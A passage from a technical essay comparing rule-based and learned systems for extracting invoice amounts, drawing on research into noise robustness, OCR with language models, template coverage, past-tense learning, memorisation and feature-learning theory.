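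Yu and colleagues calculated the maximum factor by which each layer could enlarge a small disturbance. Averaged over six hours of speech, this factor was below 1 in every layer, so small disturbances tended to shrink as they passed through the network. For example, if each of six layers multiplied a disturbance by 0.8, about a quarter of it would remain at the end. The factor was above 1 for some inputs, as it has to be, because a network must enlarge small differences near the boundary between two sounds to tell them apart.

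Learned filtering replaced some hand engineering in speech recognition. Speech engineers had long used a correction that stretches or compresses the frequency scale to allow for the size of a speaker's vocal tract. It reduced word errors by 9% in an older statistical recogniser, by 7% in a network with one hidden layer, and by only 2% in a network with seven. This suggests that the deeper network had already learned to ignore most of the difference between speakers. Its input was hand-designed frequency bands, though, so the result supports learning features on top of hand-made ones but doesn't show that a network can do without them.

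The filtering shrinks a disturbance only if the disturbance is small and the input resembles the training data. Yu and colleagues trained a network on 269 hours of wideband recordings, which include higher frequencies that narrowband recordings lack. It got 27.5% of words wrong on wideband speech and 53.5% wrong on narrowband speech. When they converted 197 of the training hours to narrowband and trained again, the error rate dropped to 29.3% on narrowband speech and rose only to 28.3% on wideband speech.

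Background noise gave a similar result. The Aurora 4 test adds street, restaurant, airport and other noise to speech. A network trained on a mixture of clean and noisy speech got 13.4% of the words wrong, matching the best published system, which adapted to each environment and speaker. A network trained only on clean speech got 30.6% wrong, worse than the 23.6% of a plain older recogniser trained on the mixture. On this test, noise in the training data mattered more than using a network. The training and test sets used the same six types of noise, so the 13.4% doesn't show how the network would cope with a new type.

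### Typing errors in translation

Noise hurt translation systems even more. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added errors to the input of three neural translation systems. One of them, Nematus, scored 34.2 on clean German text in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When they replaced one letter in every word with one from a neighbouring key, its score fell to 0.6. When they instead replaced about 40% of the words with real misspellings, collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, it scored 10.7.

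This is far more noise than a 2% character error rate. But a native German speaker had no trouble with a passage of scrambled words that the systems failed on, so the passage still contained the information needed to understand it. The systems had learned representations of characters or pieces of words, but these didn't make them robust to errors that had been rare in training.

Running misspelt German through a spell checker first raised Google Translate's score from 18.6 to 25.0, still well short of the 38.7 it scored on clean text. The same step slightly lowered its score on Czech. Training on errors worked much better, but only for errors of the same kind. A network that builds each word's representation from its letters scored 14.0 on the German misspellings after training on clean text and 34.6 after training on misspellings, but the version trained on misspellings scored just 4.8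 on keyboard slips. Training on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard slips and misspellings gave scores between 29.8 and 31.6 on every kind of text, but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points. The results on misspellings are somewhat inflated because the training and test errors came from the same list.

A follow-up, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), found that training on artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to natural errors, and changed the score on clean text by less than one point. On a separate collection of noisy text, the same training made no significant difference. *Robust Information Extraction From Unstructured Documents* (Namysł, 2023) reports that noise-aware training also improved the labelling of names and parts of speech in text with OCR errors.

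These results agree with the Deep Speech control experiment, in which the network trained on noise was the one that coped with it. OCRMiner uses a handmade list of common confusions for a similar purpose. In both approaches, somebody has to find out what the noise looks like, but training lets the developer supply examples of it without working out a penalty for each confusion.

### Language models on OCR text

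A pretrained language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, including misspellings, so it might already have learned the kinds of error that OCR makes. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, tested this with five small open models on clean and OCR versions of the same documents. On 347 receipts, Qwen2.5-7B returned almost all the requested fields from either version, which was easy because the prompt named the four fields. But the share of values that were exactly right fell from 68.7% on clean text to 57.4% with the best of three OCR engines and 42.4% with the worst.

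On 100 receipts from another set, which list many more prices, the exact score dropped from 87.4% on clean text to 48.6% with the best OCR engine and 14.7% with the worst. Misread letters don't account for all of this loss, because the OCR text also had words in a different order.

The problem of the lost digit on the invoice also occurred on a receipt. OCR turned the date 7/6/2016 into "7/0z018", from which the model produced 7/02/2018, a believable date with the wrong year. Anvari also found that accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to choosing a model. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the model that did best on OCR text was not the one that did best on clean text. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and larger ones may tolerate more noise, but they can't restore a digit that is missing from the text.

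Results for question answering are similar. In *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) asked six models questions about historical documents, using either raw OCR text or corrected text. On one measure, whether the reply contained the right answer, scores were 8% to 15% lower with raw text than with corrected text in English, and 19% to 22% lower in French. The raw French text was cleaner, with a mean character error rate of about 5% against 10% for the English, so the error rate again predicts the damage poorly. Piryani and colleagues also tested German, but their human raters judged most of the German questions and answers to be bad.

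An obvious remedy is to have a model correct the text first. Piryani and colleagues tried this on 513 English questions, with mixed results:

| Text given to the model | Reply matches the answer exactly | Reply contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | 16.8% | 58.1% |
| Raw OCR | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| Raw OCR, corrected by a model | 12.3% | 43.1% |

Correction by a model won back some of the exact answers but reduced the number of replies that contained the answer at all.

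BM25, a standard search formula with no learned representation, ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval compares learned representations of the query and the document. According to *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026), better OCR improved both methods, and noisy or missing text was a dominant cause of failure. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) combined the two methods on OCR text from archives. Having a language model correct the text first raised the relevance of the results from 75.4% to 78.0%, and the correctness of the answers based on them from 61.4% to 62.6%.

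In exact matching, longer queries are also more likely to fail, because every extra letter is another chance of failure. But Repushko and Chepel found that longer queries tolerated more noise in their searches of papyri, as we would expect of methods that give credit for a partial match.

### Rules and a language model on the same noisy text

The most direct comparison comes from archaeology. In *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata*, Naghavi, Hagmann and colleagues (2026) extracted fields such as vessel type and find number from handwritten records of Roman pottery. They compared a rule-based extractor, built from regular expressions and lists of permitted terms, with the language model Qwen3-8B, which had eight worked examples in its prompt. Both received the same text for 450 test records, at three levels of quality. The error rates in the table ignore text order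 because the notes are scattered over the page.

| Text given to both extractors | Character errors | Fields right, rules | Fields right, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed by people | none | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Recogniser retrained on 57 records | 1.1% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Same recogniser before retraining | 15.6% | 30.0% | 29.1% |

The first drop in the table fits the argument from noise. With 1.1% of characters wrong, the rules lost 7.8 percentage points and the model lost 6.0. The rules' loss is close to the roughly 7.5% that the survival formula gives for a seven-character string at that error rate, and a typical code in these records, "f/ox GK", has seven characters. With heavy noise, though, both extractors lost about another 62 points, and the model did not score higher than the rules at any noise level.

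The comparison unfairly favoured the rules because they had produced the first draft of the answer key, which a specialist then corrected in 3.75% of the records. Their 99.5% score was therefore nearly guaranteed, and the model lost points for departing from their conventions even on perfect text. With an independent answer key, the model might have outscored the rules on the noisy versions. The choice of extractor would still have mattered much less than the quality of the text. Retraining the recogniser on 57 records raised the rules' score by 62 points, while the two extractors' scores differed by less than one point on each noisy version.

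The rules and the model failed in different ways. When OCR had garbled a term, the rules usually found no match and left the field empty, whereas the model tended to output the closest term it had learned. For surface treatment, one of the hardest fields, the rules left out about 41% of the values from one recogniser's text, and the model gave a wrong value for about 37%. In the accounts office, a clerk would notice an empty field and look at the scan, but a wrong, believable amount could be paid unchecked.

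## Counting the exceptions and ambiguous cases

Even with perfect OCR, the accounts office's rule would fail on invoices that don't follow the usual pattern. How much this matters depends on how many unusual layouts there are and how often each recurs. A programmer could write rules in a few days for twenty unusual layouts that arrive every week, but it wouldn't be worth writing them for five thousand layouts that each arrive once a year.

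### What each extra template covers

Suppose the office receives 100,000 invoices a year from 10,000 suppliers, each with its own layout, and that the suppliers follow a Zipf distribution, in which frequency is proportional to 1/rank. The second-largest supplier then sends half as many invoices as the largest, and the hundredth sends a hundredth as many. Templates for the k largest suppliers cover a share

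(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000)

of all invoices, where the denominator is about 9.79.

| Suppliers with a template | Share of invoices covered | Invoices a year for the last template written |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 1,022 |
| 100 | 53% | 102 |
| 1,000 | 76% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1 |

The first 100 templates cover 53% of the invoices, and the next 900 add only 23 percentage points. If a template takes an hour to write and a clerk can type in an invoice in three minutes, a template saves as much time as it took to write within a year only if the supplier sends at least 20 invoices in that year. The office should therefore stop after about 510 templates, which cover 70% of its invoices.

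Real distributions are also heavily skewed. Krieger, Drews and Funk (2023), in *Automated invoice processing*, collected 1,059 invoices that a large German firm received from 259 suppliers. One supplier sent 348 of them, about a third, which is twice the share a Zipf distribution would give it. A single template for that supplier would have handled many invoices for little work.

But the largest suppliers are also the most likely to switch from documents that someone has to read to structured data. Krieger and colleagues cite a finding that 25% to 30% of the invoices at most large companies arrive as structured data, mostly from frequent trading partners. If the ten largest suppliers in the example switched to structured data, templates for the next 100 would cover only 34% of the remaining invoices.

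Published template counts are consistent with this. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier reports of hundreds of supplier templates in one case and thousands in another. Holt and Chisholm (2018), in *Extracting structured data from invoices*, note that the Australian payments provider BPAY has 26,000 registered billers, any of which may change its format. According to *CUTIE* (2019), the commercial system Intellix needs a person to mark the relevant fields on each template, while another commercial system, smartFIX, uses rules designed specially for each template.

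These counts understate what rules can do, because a general rule can cover many suppliers at once. Ha and Horák's OCRMiner, for example, searches for keywords and doesn't need a template for each supplier. Suppose a general rule works for 80% of suppliers, large and small alike. The office then needs templates only for the 200 or so of its 1,000 largest suppliers that the rule doesn't work for, and its coverage rises to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.76, or about 95%. Before choosing, the office therefore needs to know how many invoices the best general rule gets wrong and how many different suppliers sent them.

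### When exceptions collide

Several general rules can apply to the same invoice, a problem that supplier templates avoid. Suppose the program returns zero if the page contains the word "paid", and otherwise returns the amount nearest to "TOTAL DUE". If a new supplier prints "Deposit paid 200.00", the program returns zero although the customer still owes 1,048.00.

The programmer fixes this by adding a rule that runs first and returns the amount nearest to "TOTAL DUE" if the page mentions a deposit. Next month an invoice arrives with a deposit line and a large PAID stamp, because the customer has since settled the balance. The deposit rule returns 1,048.00, so the office pays twice. Neither order of the two rules works for both invoices. The programmer has to narrow the "paid" rule so that it ignores the word on a deposit line, then check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

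A set of n general rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, which is 190 pairs for 20 rules and 19,900 for 200. The two rules in most pairs never apply to the same real invoice, but the programmer needs a large set of test invoices to find out which ones do.

The best-known example of this kind of upkeep is XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used in the 1980s to check and complete orders for its VAX computers. It grew from under a thousand rules to several thousand, and engineers kept revising them as Digital brought out new parts. Its input was a clean list of components, so noise didn't cause this upkeep. Digital still used XCON for years, so heavy maintenance alone doesn't show that a rule system was a bad choice.

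### One model for every layout

CloudScan does not use templates. Palm and colleagues trained and tested it on 326,471 invoices from 8,911 senders, treating each sender as one layout. They split the data once by invoice, so that most test layouts also appeared in training, and once by sender, so that none did.

Krieger and colleagues made a similar comparison six years later, using their much smaller collection and 14 fields instead of eight. Their systems included a random forest (many decision trees that vote) with hand-made features, and LayoutLM, a network pretrained on a large collection of documents. They also tested Chargrid, a network that receives the characters on the page, and BERTgrid, which has the same design but receives word representations from a pretrained language model.

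| Study and system | Average F1, familiar layouts | Average F1, new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Palm: hand-made features, learned weights | 0.887 | 0.788 |
| Palm: recurrent network | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| Krieger: random forest, hand-made features | 0.829 | 0.399 |
| Krieger: Chargrid | 0.799 | 0.379 |
| Krieger: BERTgrid | 0.789 | 0.470 |
| Krieger: LayoutLM | 0.876 | 0.702 |

The 0.840 and 0.702 are not comparable, since the two studies used different fields, scoring and amounts of data. But within each study, the systems differ little on familiar layouts and much more on new ones. CloudScan had hardly any room for improvement on familiar layouts. When Palm and colleagues replaced the classifier's output with the correct labels, the whole system still reached only 0.925, mainly because of OCR errors and typed-in values that didn't match the page.

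Krieger's results are stronger evidence for pretraining than for learned features. Chargrid learned its features from about a thousand invoices and did no better than the random forest on familiar or new layouts. BERTgrid, which used pretrained word representations, did about the same as Chargrid on familiar layouts and nine points better on new ones. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of pretraining, but BERTgrid also worked at half the resolution, and the scores varied widely between fields.

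Hand-engineered features can also do well outside the laboratory. Holt and Chisholm's system, Sypht, feeds such features to a set of decision trees. On 129 Australian invoices, it got 92.8% of values right, averaged over six fields, while the best of three rival products got 72.6%. But Holt and Chisholm worked for the company that sells Sypht, and at least one of the rivals didn't support Australian fields. Holt and Chisholm kept the test invoices out of the training data, but they don't report excluding other invoices from the same suppliers.

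None of these tests includes a template system either, but they suggest that a learned system can read many of the rare cases that nobody would write a template for.

### Regular and irregular verbs in one network

A network that reads every supplier's invoices has to store the general pattern and its exceptions in the same weights. Researchers have spent forty years studying how this can work in a much cleaner problem, the English past tense. Most verbs add "-ed", but "go" becomes "went" and "sing" becomes "sang".

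*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that produced both regular and irregular past tenses without any explicit rule. The network broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds, so "cat" became #ka, kat and at#, where # marks the edge of the word. It represented the triples by features of their sounds and learned weights from those features to the features of the past form.

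A simplified example with invented weights shows how one set of weights can hold both a rule and an exception. Suppose the ending "-ed" starts with a score of +2 for every verb, and the triple "ing#" adds −3. Then "walk" scores +2 and takes "-ed", while "sing" scores −1 and changes its vowel. The verb "ping" contains the same triple, so it would wrongly become "pang" unless training gave some other part of the word a positive weight. Exceptions spread to similar words, which helps with "sling" (like "fling") but causes errors with regular verbs like "ping".

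Rumelhart and McClelland's network did make the "pang" mistake. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized the network in 1988, estimating that its strongest output was the right form for only about 67% of verbs. It also produced blends such as "ated", which children hardly ever say. Some of their objections concerned the input encoding. In the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight", but both contain exactly the same triples, so the network couldn't distinguish them. "Slit" and "silt", by contrast, had no triples in common.

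Pinker and Prince proposed a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for irregular ones. In a later letter, they said they had never claimed that neural networks couldn't learn the past tense in principle, and that their concern was how people do it.

The encoding was a hand-made feature, so a network that learned its own description of the sounds might avoid the problem. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) tested such a network in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*. The network reads a verb one sound at a time, learns a representation of each sound, and writes the past form one sound at a time. They compared it with a program that derives explicit rules from pairs of verb forms, using sound features supplied by linguists. Their data had 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular.

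| Verbs | Rule learner, % right | Network, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, in training | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Irregular, in training | 0.0 | 97.6 |
| Regular, new | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Irregular, new | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| All new verbs | 94.5 | 95.1 |

The network's results clearly answer the objection that one mechanism can't learn both regular and irregular verbs, but they are a much weaker argument against rules. The network and the rule learner were statistically tied on new verbs, and the network's large lead was on irregular verbs whose correct forms were in its training data. A programmer could match that performance by having the rule learner check a list of those verbs first. Kirov and Cotterell themselves point out that looking up an irregular verb amounts to applying a rule with a very specific condition.

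The network got some irregular verbs right without training on them, which a list of exceptions can't do. Most were compounds of familiar verbs, such as "retell" and "withdraw", and one was "sling", which follows "fling" and "cling". In exchange, the network occasionally made a strange error on a regular verb, such as "thun" for "thinned".

### What the network does with unfamiliar words

Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (*Are we there yet?*, 2019) confirmed the network's accuracy on trained verbs but found problems with invented verbs, for which it had no stored answer. They trained the network 20 times from different random starting weights. The correlation between its probabilities for regular forms and those of human speakers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Even when they combined 50 networks, an older rule-based model fitted the human data best on six of eight measures.

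For an engineer, the differences between runs are less of a concern than the odd individual answers, because the runs nearly always agreed on the most likely form and differed mainly on the second choice. The combined network ranked an irregular form first for four invented verbs, about 7% of the total, where people nearly always chose the regular one. One network turned "stip" into "stup", even though the verbs with the most similar learned representations were regular.

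Corkery and colleagues also found good evidence of learned features. The ending "-ed" has three pronunciations, depending on the sound before it, and the network grouped those sounds almost exactly by the pronunciation they require, without being given the categories. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) found a similar distinction in much larger language models. The sound cue for choosing between "a" and "an" lies along a single direction in their word representations, though the paper notes that this alone doesn't prove the models use it.

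English is an easy case because its regular pattern is also by far the most common. German has five main plural endings, and none is used for more than half of nouns. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of 24 invented nouns, half of which rhymed with real words. Speakers used "-(e)n" more often for the nouns that didn't rhyme than for those that did (34.7% of answers against 25.0%), and "-s" slightly more often (6.4% against 4.2%). A network of Kirov and Cotterell's type didn't reproduce this shift. It favoured the most common ending and failed to learn when speakers use the rarer ones.

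If a network for invoices behaves the same way, it handles an unusual invoice as it would a typical one. That is a reasonable guess when nothing better is available, but the wrong default if unusual layouts tend to come from suppliers with unusual terms.

The argument about human speakers remains unsettled. McClelland and Patterson maintain that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and that its use depends on a verb's sound and meaning, which a uniform rule would not predict. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it was unclear which side had won. The accounts office can get its amounts right without an answer to this question.

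### Why rare cases have to be memorised

The irregular verbs in training were few enough to list, but invoices include many rare cases that may each appear only once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out what a learning system loses by ignoring such cases.

Suppose a training set has n examples, and one of them is unlike all the others. It may be a fluke that will never recur, or it may belong to a group that makes up about 1/n of all data, in which case another member will probably turn up among the next n examples. A single example doesn't reveal which it is. A system that ignores all such examples therefore loses the useful ones along with the flukes. Feldman proves that its error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

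τ₁ × (number of once-seen examples that it gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the average true frequency of a case that appeared exactly once in training.

In Feldman's example, 50,000 kinds of case follow a Zipf distribution and the training set has 50,000 examples. The problem has ten equally common answers, and even the best possible system gets about 15% wrong. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Ignoring these single examples lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

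This argument applies to any method that learns from examples, not only neural networks, and a library of supplier templates is a kind of memorisation too. The argument assumes that a label is probably right. Feldman notes that memorising a wrong label can do harm when there are many correct examples of the same kind, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that it may hurt performance when labels are very noisy. The survey also says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

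Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real images. They measured how strongly a training example was memorised by how much more often networks got it right when trained with it than without it. Leaving out each example in turn would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained with a given example to those trained without it.

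On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than random images did, even though they included mislabelled pictures and outliers.

In a more specific test, Feldman and Zhang looked for single training images that affected single test images. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 2.9% of the test images, most of which depended on just one training image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, they removed all the training images in such pairs. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy. In MNIST, whose digits vary much less, only 0.3% of the test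 images were affected.

Some of this benefit is an artefact, because the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from one series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and these usually showed similar-looking objects in different photographs. Rare invoices would probably benefit from both kinds of pair, since a supplier's second invoice really is a near-duplicate of its first.

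Feldman and Zhang also tested whether memorisation happens in a network's last layer or in the features it learns before that layer. They kept the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The learned features already captured most of the exceptions, placing the odd images close to others of their category. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests a further benefit of memorisation, that a network may be able to combine rare cases it has memorised separately.

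### Stating an exception instead of collecting examples

The network can't memorise a supplier's terms without examples from that supplier. If the accounts office labels 10,000 randomly chosen invoices from its Zipf-distributed suppliers, about 18% of the next invoices will come from suppliers that aren't in the training set. The network has to read those by analogy with suppliers it has seen, which will often work, but not where a supplier's terms differ from everyone else's.

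Language models seem to depend on examples too. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested models on invented words and found that accuracy followed a language's number of speakers more closely than the complexity of its grammar. Larger communities presumably write more of the text the models train on.

A rule system can handle an exception before the first example exists. Suppose a supplier writes to say that from 1 March its "total due" will include any balance from earlier invoices, which the office has already recorded separately. A programmer can add the condition the same afternoon:

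if supplier = 4417 and date ≥ 1 March, return total due − balance brought forward.

A network trained on older invoices would keep returning the larger amount until someone collected and labelled enough new invoices and retrained it. An office with a pretrained model could add the supplier's sentence to the prompt, which needs no examples either, but it would still have to check that the model follows the instruction.

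So the comparison depends on which exceptions the office knows about and can describe. Writing a rule is the easiest way to handle an exception that the office learns of from letters, contracts or tax law. For exceptions that nobody has noticed or could easily describe, examples are the only source, and a learned system can use them without anyone writing a condition for each exception.

### What "total" means in context

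Ambiguity is a different problem because it can affect the most common layouts as well as the rare ones. On the tool supplier's invoice, "Total" labels the amount before the deposit, but on other invoices it may label the sum before tax or the tax itself. Adding more keywords won't identify which amount the word refers to.

CloudScan's recurrent network starts with the same learned list of numbers for "Total" on every invoice, then combines it with the words before and after, so the resulting representation depends on the page. Suppose, for simplicity, that the representation is a single number measuring how strongly a line looks like the amount to pay, and that "Total" starts at 0.5. The trained network might add 0.3 if the next words are "Payable within 30 days", giving 0.8, or subtract 0.6 if they are "Deposit received", giving −0.1. Having different numbers for the same word allows the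 network to select different amounts. Real networks use hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.

A rule can also use context, but somebody has to specify which words matter and where to look for them. It might accept the amount beside "Total" unless a lower line in the same column contains "due", "payable" or "balance", and unless a line between them contains "deposit", "prepayment" or "credit". Somebody has to add each new wording to one of these lists.

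Hand-made features have a similar limitation. For each neighbour of an amount, CloudScan's production system uses the word two places to the neighbour's left, among other features. On the tool supplier's invoice, the neighbour below 1,248.00 is 200.00, and the word two places to the left of 200.00 is "Deposit", so the classifier receives the clue it needs. If the line read "Deposit received with thanks 200.00", the word in that position would be "with" and the classifier would lose the clue, whereas the recurrent network receives the whole line in either case.

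The scores on new layouts fit this explanation. F1 rose from 0.803 with the hand-made context to 0.880 with the recurrent network for the sum before tax, which is easy to confuse with the final total, and from 0.832 to 0.878 for the tax itself. But invoice dates also improved by about eight points, so the benefit of context wasn't limited to words like "total".

People also find some of these distinctions hard. In Holt and Chisholm's test, Sypht got 95.3% of gross amounts right but only 80.6% of net amounts, and the three rival products got between 51% and 56% of net amounts right. Human annotators agreed least on net amounts, because invoices differ in whether subtotals include discounts and delivery charges. A buyer should settle such definitions before testing any system, because otherwise both rules and training labels will carry the same ambiguity.

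Training data can also hide an ambiguity. CloudScan gets its labels by searching the page for the value that a customer confirmed. On an invoice without tax, the net and gross amounts are equal, so the same number receives both labels and the network can't learn to tell them apart from that example. For the same reason, a test on such invoices scores a system as correct even when it picks the wrong amount.

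Context can help only if it is part of the input. "Write" and "right" sound the same but have the past tenses "wrote" and "righted", and neither Kirov and Cotterell's network nor the rule learner could distinguish them, because both received only the sounds. Similarly, if the tool supplier acknowledges the deposit in an email but leaves it off the invoice, no system that reads only the invoice can determine that the customer owes 1,048.00.

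## Checking whether there is enough data to learn a representation

Version 2 uses training examples only to set the weights of features that people have already chosen. A network also has to learn the features from the examples, which takes more data. Before choosing a network, the accounts office should therefore ask how many invoices this requires and whether it has them.

### What adaptable features can gain

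Suppose the right answer is a smooth function f of d input numbers. A version 2 system approximates f by a weighted sum of n fixed functions, c₁h₁(x) + … + cₙhₙ(x), and training sets only the weights c. A network with one hidden layer also uses a weighted sum of n functions, but each has the form φ(a·x + b), where φ is an S-shaped curve, and training sets a and b for each function as well as the weights.

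Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, compared the two. He measured how much f oscillates by

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

where f̂(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω in f, and considered the class of all functions for which C_f is at most C. For every function in this class, some network with n units has a squared error of order 1/n. For any n fixed functions, however well chosen, the class contains an f on which their squared error is at least of order n^(−2/d).

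With 20 inputs, and ignoring constants, a network with 1,000 units has an error of about 0.001, while 1,000 fixed functions have an error of 1,000^(−0.1), or about 0.5. Halving the error takes twice as many units in the network but about a thousand times as many fixed functions.

A space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of different waves. Given 2n of them, a set of n fixed functions can capture at most half of each wave on average, so it must miss at least half of one of them. Training can instead adjust a network's units to match whichever waves the target function f contains.

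This result supports networks less strongly than it seems to. It compares only how fast the errors shrink. With the constants in Barron's proof, the minimum error for fixed functions in this example is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ C², far below the 0.001 C² he guarantees for the network. His bounds prove an advantage for the network only beyond roughly 100 million units. The minimum also applies to the worst function in the class, and a person who knows something about f can choose fixed functions that suit it.

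Barron also pointed out that C_f can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, in which case the network would need exponentially many units. He knew of no training method that provably finds an accurate network in a reasonable time.

The theorem concerns the number of units, but the office needs to know the number of examples. In *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, Barron worked out the error of a network fitted to N examples. Up to a constant, his bound is

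C_f²/n + (nd/N) log N.

More units reduce the first term and increase the second, because each unit adds weights that training has to estimate. With 20 inputs, 10,000 examples and C_f = 1, the best compromise is about seven units. Under the bound, using 1,000 units is justified only with about 400 million examples. Modern networks often work well with more weights than examples, so the bound is far too pessimistic as a forecast, but it shows that learning features can take a lot of data even when they need few units.

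### How many examples it takes to find the right features

In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) calculated how many examples a network needs to learn a representation. The inputs are d independent, normally distributed numbers. The answer is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions. A direction is a weighted sum of the inputs, such as the total minus the deposit. The learner isn't given the directions in advance.

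Gradient descent can find the relevant directions in its first step. On average, that step moves the first layer's weights according to a d × d matrix of the polynomial's average second derivatives, which involves only those directions. Estimating this matrix takes about d² examples. The second layer then has to fit a polynomial in r variables instead of d. The table gives the orders of magnitude for d = 100 inputs, r = 2 relevant directions and degree four, ignoring constants and logarithms.

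| Starting point | Examples needed | With d = 100, r = 2, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features chosen without knowing the directions | dᵖ | 100,000,000 |
| A network that learns the directions | d²r + drᵖ | 21,600 |
| Features from a person who knows the directions | rᵖ | 16 |
| A network pretrained on another task with the same directions | rᵖ | 16, after about 20,000 for pretraining |

The true numbers would be larger, but the order of the rows is informative. Learned features need much less data than fixed features chosen without knowledge of the problem, and features chosen by a person who knows what matters need even less. Pretraining can match those hand-chosen features if the earlier task depended on the same directions.

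The network's advantage requires the matrix to reveal every relevant direction. Damian and colleagues describe polynomials for which it doesn't, and argue, partly heuristically, that gradient descent then needs at least about d^(p/2) examples for d inputs and degree p, which is a million for 100 inputs and degree six. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) considers an even simpler problem, where the answer is the output of a single unit. It reports that gradient descent learns from about d log d examples, while the error of fixed-feature methods stays well above zero even with far more data. That network already had the right form, so training only had to find one direction.

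*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) gives an idea of how much data a network needs before learning features helps. It compares ordinary networks with versions whose features stay fixed at their random starting point. On synthetic tasks like the one above, the ordinary network clearly outperformed the fixed-feature version after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the two performed about equally up to roughly 10,000 examples. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of learned features, but hand-engineered features should be better than random ones, so a network would need more data to overtake them.

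The invoice results fit this pattern. Krieger and colleagues' Chargrid network, with about a thousand invoices, did no better than hand-made features, while Palm and colleagues' recurrent network, with over 300,000, did clearly better on new layouts. The two studies differ in too many other ways for us to identify a threshold between those sizes.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 extend the case for learned features to data that look more like a collection of special cases. In one, *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, the data fall into K clusters and a different direction matters in each, as different clues might matter for different groups of suppliers. The paper proves that the best-fitting network of limited size can learn this from a number of examples that grows as a power of K, because separate units can specialise in separate clusters. A rival method that also adapts its features to the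 data fails with any number of examples that grows as a power of K. The proof doesn't guarantee that ordinary training finds the best-fitting network.

Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, removed the assumption about how the inputs are distributed, which matters because real invoices don't follow a normal distribution. The task has m blocks of yes-or-no inputs, each with its own list of conditions, and the answer is yes if any block meets all of its conditions. A programmer might write a set of exceptions in the same form. Barzilai proved that a network can learn any such set in a time that grows roughly as the exponential of m^(2/3), while a fixed set of features must be exponentially large in m. The result concerns computing time and the number of features, not how many invoices the office needs to label. The designer also has to know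 which inputs belong together, because each of the network's units receives only one block.

### What a good hand-made feature is worth

All these results have to assume something about the task, because no learning method beats another on unseen cases when we average over all possible tasks. David Wolpert published this no-free-lunch theorem in 1996.

Suppose, for example, that three yes-or-no features describe an invoice. There are then eight kinds of invoice, and the office knows the right answer (pay or query) for five of them. The other three could have any of 2³ = 8 combinations of answers. Whatever a method predicts, it gets 1.5 of the three right on average over those combinations. It can do better only if some combinations are more likely than others and it favours the likely ones.

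In practice some combinations are much more likely than others, because similar invoices usually need similar answers. Networks are also designed to favour some patterns over others, so the theorem is not an argument against them. But it does explain why a good hand-made feature reduces the number of examples needed. The feature "this amount equals the subtotal plus tax" contains a fact about accounting that a network would otherwise have to infer from examples. Palm and colleagues' Attend, Copy, Parse network was trained on 1.15 million invoices and still got fewer totals right than the production system that had this check.

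Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh found in 2021 that hand-made features could still beat learned ones on photographs when image classifiers were trained under differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training example has much influence on the result. The training procedure limits how much each example contributes to each step and adds random noise. Both measures reduce what a network can learn from each example and make it especially hard to memorise rare cases.

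At moderate levels of privacy, simple linear classifiers with hand-designed image features clearly beat networks trained end to end. To do better, the networks needed either much more private data or features learned from similar public images. The accounts office doesn't have to meet this privacy constraint, but the constraint affects a network much as a shortage of data would, so the result suggests that good hand-designed features are most valuable where examples are scarce.

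### Estimating the requirement from a learning curve

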